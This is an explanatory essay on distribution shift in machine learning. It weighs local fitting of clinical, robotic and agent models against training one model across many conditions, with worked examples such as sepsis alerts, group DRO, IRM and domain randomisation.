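# Fitting a model to its place of use, training it across many conditions, or writing part of it by hand

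## Why a model that passed its tests can fail where it is used

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure sets by working through examples. A hospital's sepsis model, for instance, uses a patient's temperature, pulse and laboratory results to estimate the probability that the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many such models are frozen, meaning that their parameters no longer change once they are in use, but the conditions around them do. Patients get older, laboratories buy new equipment, and a vendor sells a model built on one city's records to a hospital in another. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. The place of use is the setting (a hospital, a city, a robot, a company) where the model works after training.

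The loss can be large. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, cites a model that predicted outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital whose records its developers had used, but 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model therefore misranked about 9 in 100 such pairs at the university hospital and 26 in 100 at the safety-net hospital.

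### Two distributions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes training data as coming from a distribution p0, while the data in use may come from a different distribution, p*. A distribution assigns a probability to each combination of an input x (the patient's record) and a correct answer y (sepsis or no sepsis). Developers usually have plenty of labelled examples (inputs with their correct answers) from p0 and few or none from p*.

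Before release, developers hold back part of their data, train on the rest and score the model on the part they held back. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples. If the held-out cases are a random draw from p0, their average error estimates

R0(f) = the expected value of ℓ(f(x), y) when (x, y) comes from p0,

where f is the model and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. More test cases make the estimate tighter. But the hospital that buys the model cares about R*(f), the same average over cases from p*, and no number of further draws from p0 brings the estimate any nearer to that. Getting from one to the other takes an assumption about how p0 and p* are related, and a held-out test supplies none. Amodei and colleagues call this an "extremely brittle implicit contract": the good score is binding only if the two distributions are identical, a condition that they describe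 as hard to check and rare in practice.

### Three things that can change

The joint probability p(x, y) equals both p(x) times p(y|x) and p(y) times p(x|y), where the bar means "given". Splitting it in these ways gives three kinds of shift.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the probability of an outcome given those inputs, stays the same. For example, a hospital may take in older patients than the training hospitals did, although a patient of a given age with given results is as likely as before to have sepsis. The classical correction weights each training example by p*(x)/p0(x), where p0 is the training distribution and p* is the new one. If patients over eighty were 5% of the training data and are 20% of the new ward, each of them gets a weight of four. The weights become very large where the training data contain almost no such patients, and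 Amodei and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate becomes very large, even infinite, unless p0 and p* are close together.

In label shift, the frequency of the outcome changes. For example, sepsis becomes twice as common, while septic patients look the same as before. If the rate rises from 5% to 10%, the odds of sepsis rise by a factor of 19/9, and the odds in every prediction should rise by the same factor. A patient to whom the frozen model assigns a 20% risk therefore has a risk of about 35%. The model loses calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The order of the patients does not change, and neither does the AUROC, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would see nothing wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a worked example of the same pattern, in which accuracy drops modestly under label shift while the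 average gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0.01 to 0.15.

Real cases usually involve more than one kind of change. When the US Medicare and Medicaid agency introduced new billing codes, recorded non-severe sepsis doubled and recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, according to a study that Finlayson and colleagues cite. Reported deaths in the group fell at the same time. The new codes presumably took in milder cases, and if so, the typical features of patients recorded as septic changed along with their number.

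The third kind, concept shift, is a change in p(y|x), the relation between input and outcome. For example, older laboratory assays for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, were positive almost only after a heart attack. Newer high-sensitivity assays can be positive in a variety of conditions, so the same entry in a patient's record is now weaker evidence of a heart attack.

This last kind of shift may well be the most common in records and tables. *Week 2* (2025), a Columbia University lecture on distribution shift, reports a study of seven shifts across five tabular datasets. Performance fell markedly in 169 pairings of a training population with a target population, and in 80% of those the main cause was a changed relation between input and outcome. The usual reason is a missing variable. A one-bedroom flat rents for $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh, and a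 model that isn't given the city cannot predict both rents. This is less of a problem with photographs, because the picture usually contains what is needed to identify the object in it. If the same input calls for different answers in two places, no single function of that input can be right in both, so one must either add the variable that distinguishes the places or use different models.

More things can change for a system that takes actions. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) distinguish five for programs that learn by trial and reward: the starting situation, how the program observes the world, how its actions are carried out, how the world responds, and the reward. No method did best under every change, either in the benchmarks they reviewed or in their own small grid-world experiments.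 Anyone who claims that a robot is "robust" therefore needs to name the change it was tested under.

### Errors that give no warning

In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis alert because the model was raising false alarms. The pandemic had changed which patients came in with a fever, so fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as it had before. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The hospital was unusually lucky that the model failed in this way, because false alarms annoy people into complaining, while an alert that fails to sound for a sick patient does not.

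Monitoring the inputs catches the quiet errors caused by some shifts, but the relation between input and outcome can change while the inputs look exactly as they did. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on detecting harmful shift in models for tabular data, lists this kind of shift as undetectable without correct answers from the place of use. Inputs can also change a lot while accuracy holds, so an alarm based on inputs alone will give false alarms too. Amodei and colleagues make a related complaint about covariate shift, which assumes that p(y|x) has not changed. They argue that nobody can test this assumption because it involves answers nobody has yet.

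The other hope is that a model's confidence will fall when its accuracy does. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained image classifiers on broad categories and tested them on members of those categories that were missing from the training set. For example, a model might learn "animal" from birds and cats and then be shown a deer. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on most of their datasets and by 7 to 13 on one with denser coverage. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. On a set of living things, one standard network's accuracy fell from 89% to 57%, while its average confidence fell from 93% to 84%.

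Su and colleagues also tested the same networks on familiar images with just enough blur or noise to reduce accuracy as much as the unfamiliar subtypes had. Confidence fell by 17.3 points on average for the damaged images, but by only 9.9 for clean images of unfamiliar subtypes. A doctor who waits for low confidence before doubting the model will therefore wait too long when an image shows an unfamiliar subtype.

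Rescaling the confidence scores helps somewhat. Su and colleagues found that recalibration on familiar subtypes narrowed the gap without closing it. In satellite-image models, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that recalibration on clear images left the calibration error under cloud almost unchanged (0.400 before, 0.403 after). Rescaling also keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot help where confidence has become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Earlier work summarised in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models with more pretraining data tend to retain more of their accuracy and calibration under shift. Su and colleagues also found that pretraining reduced overconfidence, though some remained.

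### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the same training set can yield different models, some of which do better elsewhere than others. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. Which one it returns depends on accidents such as the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples.

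In one study that Finlayson and colleagues cite, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time at which staff ordered the test mattered more to a predictive model than the result did. Within one hospital, the timing and the result both track how ill the patient is, so a model can rely on either and score the same. At a hospital with different ordering routines, a model that relies on timing will perform differently from one that relies on results. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, report this sort of variation in models that predict acute kidney injury, where the random seed affected how much a model relied on operational signals and how much on physiological ones.

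In their cleanest experiment, D'Amour and colleagues compared fifty image classifiers with the same design and training data, differing only in the random seed. On the standard test, the fifty averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard score did not reliably predict which models would do better on the pixelated images. For retinal photographs, the group compared ten models that differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of data). Two of the ten had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth. The evidence on skin photographs was weaker. Accuracy varied more between models within some skin types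 than overall, but only for one type was this hard to attribute to small samples, and the group calls the result exploratory.

Later evidence is mixed on whether scale has solved underspecification. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger language models trained from different seeds converge again late in training, while those of small models never do. However, the larger models agree most on frequent words, and one would expect a distribution shift to cause trouble mainly on rare material. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared 278 pretraining runs that differed only in the seed. Among runs with nearly the same pretraining loss, performance outside the fine-tuning distribution varied 7.2-fold, and accuracy inside it was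 a poor guide to which runs would generalise. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better than another. Underspecification therefore remains a problem, and a buyer who picks the model with the best held-out score may be choosing partly by chance.

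### Sorting the remedies

Section 7 of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorted the remedies into three groups. The first assumes that the model is well-specified, meaning its family of possible functions contains the true one. The same model is then best under both p0 and p*, and the remaining concern is whether there is enough data to find it. This assumption often fails because nature is more complicated than the family allows, a problem called misspecification.

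A partially specified model assumes some features of the data and makes few or no claims about the rest. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a linear regression, y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + v, in which one assumes only that the noise v averages zero for every x. This assumption is enough to determine the weights w*, which still minimise the squared error if the distribution of x changes. It would not help in the troponin case, where the weights themselves change. Economists had developed most of the tools for such models, and in 2016 it was an open question whether they would work for complex tasks.

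The remaining family of methods trains a model on multiple distributions, in the hope that if it works on many, it will also work on a new one. One of the paper's contributors had seen this succeed in speech recognition. The paper advised stress-testing such a model on conditions substantially different from any in its training set.

Percy Liang of Stanford University proposed a programme with much the same concerns in *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, a research grant from the Future of Life Institute. The first of its three aims is "robustness to context change", which it would pursue by training for the worst case within a family of possible target distributions. The last is to detect failed assumptions while the system runs and trigger a fallback.

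Neither scheme gives much room to collecting labelled data at the place of use and training on them, because the starting assumption in 2016 was that such data would be scarce or absent. Where they are available, developers can choose among four approaches. Local fitting changes the model before use and needs data from the place of use, preferably labelled. Developers can instead train a general model on many conditions and run it everywhere unchanged, which requires varied training data. Writing part of the model by hand requires reliable knowledge, such as a physical law or a known disease rate, that also holds at the place of use. Learning in use lets part of the model keep changing after deployment and requires a usable signal, such as outcomes that arrive soon enough and are accurate enough to learn from.

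## The case for fitting the model to its place of use

The argument for local fitting starts from the fact that much of what a hospital records about its patients reflects how its staff work. *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) takes death in intensive care as its first example. Many patients who die there die because doctors stop treatment, so a model trained to predict death largely predicts whose treatment doctors will stop. That decision depends on the patient's wishes and the ward's customs. In 2020, an American doctor might have considered using such a model, built from patients in China and Italy, to ration ventilators. The right choice depended partly on whether the American ward stopped treatment for the same reasons as the Chinese and Italian wards.

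In their second example, which is hypothetical, hospital A, a large specialist centre, trains a model to identify patients likely to catch a contagious diarrhoeal infection on the ward. Staff use it successfully to prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, a rural partner, installs the same model and gets poor predictions, because hospital A has a programme to control antibiotic use and hospital B does not. The model had learned how patients fare under that programme, which was not among its inputs. Futoma and colleagues think hospital A should obviously keep using the model, because it needs one that will still work there next year. Performance elsewhere matters to hospital B, to journals with readers in many places, and to vendors who want to sell one product to everyone.

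They allow exceptions. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs might work in many countries, and a researcher studying the biology of a disease wants a model that does not depend on local routine. But they think universality is a myth for most bedside predictions, and that insisting on it often produces systems that are mediocre at many sites instead of good at one.

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a procedure for fitting a clinical model to each site that uses it. Developers usually support a clinical model with external validation, a test on data from institutions that played no part in training. Researchers often choose those institutions because their data are available, so a pass is weak evidence that the model will work for the next buyer's patients. Youssef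 and colleagues would have each site test the model on its own past records, then run it in silent mode, where the software records its predictions and compares them with what happened to the patients. The site would then fine-tune the model on the cases from the silent period and repeat the test for as long as it uses the model. They add that if a model for predicting readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, the result would need explaining, given how much the patients, the care and the record-keeping differ.

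Both articles are opinion pieces, and hospital B is invented, but there is measured evidence to support their case. In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022) trained models of the same design separately at three German hospitals. The average AUROC was 0.942 at the hospital where each model was trained and 0.863 at the other hospitals. Futoma and colleagues overstate the trade-off between local performance and generality when they call it inherent. A single model could learn both patterns if the records included the antibiotic policy and the training data came from hospitals with and without one.

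A harder problem for the local view is that a model can be accurate at a hospital and still dangerous there. Futoma and colleagues mention a well-known case in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without it, because they received more intensive care. A model trained on such records predicts a lower risk of death for those with asthma. It would pass any local test of accuracy, this year and next, because asthmatics at that hospital do survive more often. But if doctors used its predictions to send low-risk patients home, asthmatics would lose the care that had kept them alive. So a model works at a hospital only if patients do better when staff use it, and a test against past records cannot establish that.

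### Corrections that need few or no local answers

The methods of local fitting differ mainly in what the site has to supply. The least demanding is to move the decision threshold, the score above which the software raises an alert. Suppose the scores are well-calibrated probabilities and a missed case of sepsis is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. For a patient with risk p, the expected harm is 9p without an alert and 1 − p with one, so alerting is better when p exceeds 0.1. A ward with too few nurses to answer every alarm might judge a missed case to be only four times as harmful as a false alarm, which raises the threshold to 0.2.

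A hospital can change the alert threshold without retraining the model, and a week of scores is enough to see how many alerts a threshold would produce. Finding out how many septic patients it would miss requires outcome data. Sun and colleagues expected thresholds to differ between hospitals, since some would rather catch more cases and others would rather have fewer false alarms. But a new threshold doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it cannot restore an AUROC that has fallen.

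Reweighting the training examples requires local inputs but no local answers. Suppose 90% of the training patients are young and 10% are old, while the hospital's own patients divide evenly. Each young patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each old patient gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The developer trains the model again with these weights, so that an error on one old patient counts as much as the same error on nine young ones. The price is noise. A standard estimate of how many equally weighted examples a weighted set is worth is

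n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With 1,000 examples, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so n_eff is 360. The effective sample size is nearly two-thirds smaller than the actual one because half of the total weight rests on 100 old patients. If 90% of the local patients were old, n_eff would be only about 123.

Reweighting helps mainly when the model is too simple to fit both young and old patients. If one function fits both groups, the unweighted model is already right for any mixture of them, and the weights only add noise. Reweighting also assumes that patients with the same recorded details have the same risk in both places, which was not true at hospital B.

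A site can also estimate how common the outcome is among its own patients without local answers. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of septic patients (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 90% of the others (its specificity), and at the new hospital it flags 24% of everyone. If π is the true rate of sepsis there, then

0.24 = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π),

which gives π = 0.14/0.7, or 20%. Of every 24 flagged patients, 16 have sepsis and 8 do not. With this estimate, the site can make the odds correction for label shift described above.

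This depends on septic patients looking the same in both places, so that the sensitivity and specificity carry over. If the specificity at the new hospital is 0.85, the same 24% implies a true rate of just under 14%. Dividing by 0.7 also enlarges the sampling error. With 200 patients, the standard error is 3 points for the 24% and more than 4 points for the estimated 20%. The error grows as the classifier gets worse at separating the two groups, because the divisor shrinks.

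### Retraining on local cases, and measuring the machine

When the relation between input and outcome has changed, the site needs its own data with known outcomes, which it can use to fine-tune a general model. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2025), a review of models that adjust to their circumstances, describes fine-tuning as borrowing strength from the large dataset. The general model supplies what many places have in common, so the local data only have to determine how the site differs.

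A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and developers choose how many to retrain. Retraining only the last layer keeps the features the network has learned to extract from an X-ray and changes how it combines them into a diagnosis. This can work with few examples, but it helps little if the earlier layers extract the wrong features from the local scanner's images. Retraining every layer can fix that, but with only a few hundred patients, the network can also learn quirks of those patients that don't apply to others.

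LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a compromise that leaves a layer's weight matrix unchanged, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only those two. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and an inner dimension of 8, that means 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. The site can also remove the addition to recover the original model, which is useful because local training can damage other things the model had learned, including, in language models, some of their safety training. Sun and colleagues went further than fine-tuning and trained each hospital's risk models on that hospital's own records, so the hospitals shared only the models' design.

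Robots need a different method because developers often train a robot's control program in a simulator whose physics differs from the real machine's. In system identification, engineers measure the real machine and adjust the simulator to match it. They send the robot a series of commands, record how it moves, and run the same commands in the simulator. They then search for the masses, frictions and delays that make the simulated motion closest to the recorded motion, and retrain the control program in the corrected simulator.

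The engineers have to take the right measurements. For example, a cart of mass m might have a motor that pushes with a force ku when the controller sends a signal u, where k is unknown. Ignoring friction, the cart accelerates at ku/m, so test drives on a flat floor will determine only the ratio k/m, however many there are. A light cart with a weak motor can move exactly like a heavy cart with a strong one. The ratio is enough to predict the cart's motion until it has to carry something. If, for the same signal, the cart accelerates at 2 metres per second squared when empty and at 1.6 with a one-kilogram weight on top, then m/(m + 1) = 0.8, so the cart has a mass of 4 kilograms and the motor pushes with 8 newtons for that signal.

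Someone had to think of adding the weight, and if the simulator doesn't model wheel slip, no choice of k and m will reproduce a cart that slips. System identification therefore requires access to the hardware, instruments, time for retraining, and engineers who know roughly what might be wrong, which usually makes it the most expensive of these methods.

### Making the parameters depend on the place

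Fitting a separate model at every site wastes what the sites have in common. *Context-Adaptive Inference* reviews an alternative in which the parameters are a function of stated context. An ordinary model uses one set of parameters, θ, for everybody. A context-adaptive model gives each observation i its own parameters,

θ_i = f(c_i),

where c_i describes the circumstances (the antibiotic policy, say, or the make of scanner) and the developer estimates f from all the sites together. In the simplest varying-coefficient models, f is linear. For example, the weight that a sepsis model gives to fever might be a + bc, where c is the share of the ward's patients who have a viral infection. With b negative, fever counts for less as c rises. Such a model might have needed no retraining when the pandemic filled the University of Michigan Hospital with feverish patients who did not have bacterial sepsis,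 provided that somebody had thought to include c and that the training data had covered a wide enough range of it.

The review gives several reasons to prefer this to simple pooling. One is the problem it calls a phantom population. If a treatment raises blood pressure by 10 points in one group and lowers it by 10 in another group of the same size, a pooled model estimates an effect of zero, which is wrong for both groups. More flexible versions let f be any smooth function or a neural network. Smooth functions can fail where the true relation jumps, as when a hospital starts treating patients differently when they turn 65.

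The main limit is the number of hospitals in the data. Twenty hospitals give only twenty values of any variable that describes a whole hospital, however many patients each has, so f cannot depend on many such variables at once. If a new hospital's policy lies outside the range of those twenty, the model has to extrapolate.

### Fitting the software around a language model

Developers who deploy language models in a company now often leave the parameters unchanged. They typically build an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a search engine or a calendar. They write instructions about how the company does things and add retrieval, software that finds relevant company documents and puts them into the model's input. They also write code that determines which tools the agent has and when it must stop. This surrounding software is usually called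 the harness. The prompt acts roughly as the context c, since it changes what the model does without changing the parameters. *Context-Adaptive Inference* cites research in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to perform ordinary least-squares regression on examples in their input.

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) automated the fitting of the harness and tested how well the result carries over. The program runs an agent on a few training tasks. A second agent reads the records of the failures, looks for their causes and edits the harness, then the program repeats the same tasks. If the score improves, the program tries the edited harness on a separate development set. At the end, it keeps the version with the best development score.

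One of their benchmarks, GAIA2, simulates the smartphones of invented people. The program tuned the harness on one person's phone and chose between versions on a second person's. The final test covered 300 tasks on three other people's phones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.0% of these tasks with the standard harness and 62.0% with the tuned one. When the group tuned on another person's phone instead, the score on one of the three test phones rose from 51.5% to 57.4%. The harness tuned with Opus also raised the score of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 30.0% to 35.6%.

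The gain disappeared when Park and colleagues removed the checks on generalisation, which were the development set and the step in which an agent reviews earlier edits. Only the training tasks then guided the tuning, and the resulting harness scored 50.6%, no better than the standard one. One of its edits redirected messages for the user through a new tool. After that edit, the agent failed 22% of the development tasks it had originally got right, up from 8% before.

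In a second test, on software projects, the gains transferred unevenly. After tuning on a Python project, the agent's success rate rose from 40.6% to 58.0% on another Python project, but only from 31.0% to 36.5% on a Go project and from 41.1% to 43.5% on a TypeScript project, even though the development tasks came from Go and JavaScript projects. The difference may have nothing to do with language, since each language had only one test project, but it is what we would expect if some of the edits suited Python work in particular.

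These results are clearer evidence for fitting the harness than for fitting it to a particular place. Much of the gain must have come from general improvements, since people whose phones were not used in the tuning also benefited. Park and colleagues did not tune a harness on a test person's own phone for comparison, so we don't know how much purely local tuning would add. The tuning also cost money. On GAIA2, the program generated 39 edits for about $570, an average of $14.56 each. That excludes about 1,000 trial runs of the agent, each with about 550,000 tokens (word fragments) of input.

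### Restricting the system to places it fits

An operator can also reduce the mismatch by limiting where a system may run. Fine-tuning moves the model towards p*, while a restriction removes from p* the cases that the training data hardly cover. In Sun and colleagues' hospitals, a model could raise alerts only in departments where it had met the acceptance criteria. Futoma and colleagues similarly suggest that hospital A's model might suit hospital C, a neighbouring centre with much the same practices.

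Driverless cars are the most developed example. California's rules require a company to state its operational design domain, the conditions in which its system "is designed to properly operate", including area, type of road, speed and weather. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which the company filed with the state in August, covers all types of road, all speed limits, day and night, rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road and limits the service to an area on a map. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, the software should bring it to a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop. Waymo describes its technology as "highly transferable", but it still completes a validation process before running without drivers in any new area.

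Maps are part of the local fitting. Waymo explains in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars use a detailed map as an extra input alongside their sensors, which leaves more computing power for detours and temporary stop signs. The service has grown area by area. Electrek (2026) reported that it covered roughly 1,100 square miles in April and more than 1,400 in May. The April areas ranged from about 25 square miles in Houston to about 315 in Phoenix. In July, Waymo announced driverless operation in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, with its own employees as the first passengers (Quartz, 2026). California approved a much wider area in August, but rides would not become available throughout it immediately, according to eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California*.

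Tesla set out to build one system for all roads. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in a call transcribed by AlphaStreet that a software update would make millions of Teslas already on the road fully self-driving. If he is right, adding a city should cost very little. In July 2025 he expected Tesla's ride-hailing to reach about half the US population by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026). But in April 2026 Tesla launched unsupervised rides in two more cities, Dallas and Houston, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). In the San Francisco Bay Area, the service still used the version of Tesla's software that requires a driver's active supervision, according to the company's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

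Waymo and Tesla differ in too many other ways for this to be a controlled test of local against general models. Waymo's cars carry lidar (laser ranging) and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo also began in 2009 and uses a separate safety system to check each path that the driving software proposes. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, criticises rivals' reliance on single "end-to-end" systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), but he has a commercial interest in that view. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, but this is its own analysis and compares its cars with human drivers, not with Tesla.

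Waymo's approach is closer to a general driver with local maps, checks and limits than to a purely local driver. Waymo (2022) described software meant to generalise from place to place, tested across 13 states, and the company now prefers a few large models trained on all its data. Still, the two companies' records show that by mid-2026 both were opening driverless service one city at a time, including the one that had planned to do without local preparation.

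### What it costs, and what happens when the place changes

Fine-tuning needs local answers, which accumulate slowly. If 5% of admitted patients develop sepsis, a hospital has to follow about 2,000 of them to collect 100 cases. The answers may also be inaccurate. Sun and colleagues took theirs from discharge diagnosis codes, which required no extra data collection but depend on billing rules as well as disease. Someone then has to extract the data, run the training and decide whether the result is good enough to use. A university hospital may employ people who can do this, but hospital B, where the imported model failed, probably doesn't.

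A locally fitted model has to be rebuilt at the next site with that site's own data. A hundred hospitals would need a hundred sets of labelled cases and a hundred models to maintain, whereas a vendor could sell one general model to all of them. Supporters of local fitting reply that other sites can still reuse the method for building the model. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, proposes sharing recipes for local models in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), and Futoma and colleagues expect one hospital to apply another's methods to its own patients. Sun and colleagues turned their method into software that prepares the data, trains the models and tests them, so that service engineers could run it at each hospital. Reusing a method saves most of the design work, but each hospital still has to find enough cases and someone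 to judge the result.

The place of use also changes over time. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that patients and methods of measurement vary over time as well as between hospitals, so one successful test cannot validate a model permanently. This objection is most serious for a closely fitted model, which relies on local details that may not last. Hospital A's infection model could fail at hospital A soon after the antibiotic policy ended.

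Futoma, Youssef and their colleagues accept this, so they want hospitals to keep checking their models. If hospital A knows that its model depends on the antibiotic policy, it knows to update the model when the policy ends. Over short periods, the loss in performance may be small. In the German hospitals, the average AUROC was 0.948 on past records and 0.942 in live use in the first half of 2021, a much smaller drop than the one between hospitals.

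Repeated checks are weaker at small sites, though. Suppose a hospital sees 50 septic patients a quarter and its model has been catching 80% of them. The quarterly figure has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so a fall to 70% could easily be mistaken for chance variation. Waiting for 200 cases would halve the error but take a year. Checks also become harder to interpret once the alerts are live, because doctors treat the patients the model flags, and treatment changes the outcomes used to test the model.

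## The case for training one model across many conditions

A company that sells a sepsis model doesn't know which hospitals will buy it, and even a hospital that fits a model to its own wards can't tell what they will be like in three years. If nobody can foresee the conditions of use, the best bet is a general model, one that already works in many different places. A general model also needs no local work, so Hospital B, the rural hospital that probably had nobody to repair its imported model, could install one.

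Each hospital can be treated as one draw from a population of hospitals, so a developer who trains at a single hospital has a sample of one, however many patients it treats. With records from fifty hospitals, the developer can train on forty and test on the other ten. The average error at those ten estimates the error at a new hospital from the same population. The developer still has to assume that p0 and p* match, but the assumption is now about populations of hospitals, which include many kinds of variation not found among one hospital's patients.

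### What the training minimises

Suppose the data come from m conditions, and let R_e(f) be the average penalty of model f in condition e. The simplest approach is to pool everything and minimise the average over all examples,

R_pool(f) = (n_1/n) R_1(f) + … + (n_m/n) R_m(f),

where condition e supplies n_e of the n examples. Large hospitals therefore count for more than small ones. Suppose a city hospital supplies 9,000 patients and a rural one 1,000. Model A is wrong about 5% of the city patients and 25% of the rural ones, while model B is wrong about 9% and 12%. The pooled error is 7% for A and 9.3% for B, so pooled training prefers A, although the rural hospital would much rather have B.

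Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error in the worst condition instead:

R_worst(f) = the largest of R_1(f), …, R_m(f).

By this standard B is better, with 12% against 25%. The training program typically keeps a weight for each condition, raises the weights where the model does badly, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the weighted error. If a new hospital's patients are a mixture of the training groups, in any proportions, then, sampling error aside, the error there cannot exceed the worst group's, because a weighted average is never larger than its largest term. This guarantee does not cover a hospital where the relation between input and outcome is new. Group DRO is also vulnerable to bad data. If one hospital recorded half its diagnoses wrongly, no model can do well there, and training will give up accuracy everywhere else for small gains on unreliable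 records.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) favours relations that hold in every condition. Recall the models that relied on when staff ordered a test. Suppose a measure of illness rises by 2 points for each unit of ordering urgency at one hospital and by 1 point at another. If the two hospitals supply similar amounts of data, pooled training on urgency alone settles on a slope of about 1.5, which is too low for the first hospital and too high for the second. The usual practical version of IRM minimises

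the sum over e of R_e(f) + λ · (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²,

where w is a number that multiplies the model's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero when no rescaling of the output would reduce the error in that condition. With a slope of 1.5, scaling the output up would help at the first hospital and scaling it down would help at the second, so neither derivative is zero and the model pays a penalty at both. A laboratory result with the same slope at both hospitals incurs no penalty. With a large λ, training therefore tends to drop the urgency and keep the result.

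Local fitting would instead learn each hospital's own slope for urgency. IRM gives up the accuracy those slopes provide to try to avoid a large error at a third hospital. The penalty also depends on training conditions that differ in the right respect. If every hospital in the data ordered tests the same way, urgency would look as invariant as physiology.

### Randomising a simulator

Records from another hospital are hard to get, but a developer can create new conditions in a simulator on demand. Domain randomisation trains one model across many simulated conditions by redrawing the simulator's properties at random. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work from 1995 that added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors, and was arguably the first to transfer a controller learned in simulation to a real robot.

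The developers train a policy, a program that chooses an action from what it observes, by letting it try things and rewarding success. If ξ stands for the simulator's properties (masses, frictions, delays) and p(ξ) for the distribution from which they are drawn, the policy π should maximise

J(π) = the average of J(π, ξ) over ξ drawn from p(ξ),

where J(π, ξ) is the expected total reward in a simulator with properties ξ.

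In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues used the method to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They chose 95 properties to vary and a range for each. A link of the arm could have between a quarter and four times its normal mass. The puck could weigh between 100 and 400 grams (the real one weighed about 200), and its friction could vary fifty-fold. The program drew new values at the start of each episode, an attempt lasting about four seconds. It held most of them fixed until the end, but sensor noise and the delay between actions changed at every step. Training took about 100 million simulated steps, or eight hours on a 100-core cluster. Peng and colleagues then ran the policy on a real arm without further training.

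Their best policy put the puck within 7 centimetres of the target in 89% of 28 trials, although they had made little effort to match the simulator to the arm. When they attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid, the success rate was 91%. A simpler network succeeded in about two-thirds of 12 real trials when trained with randomisation, and in none of 10 when trained without it.

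The choice of what to vary mattered a good deal. The best policy's success rate fell from 89% to 29% when the delay between actions was held fixed in training, and to 25% without simulated sensor noise. Holding the masses of the arm's links fixed reduced it only to 64%. The samples are small, but the differences for delay and noise are too large to be due to chance. Randomising only the obvious physical quantities would have produced a much worse robot.

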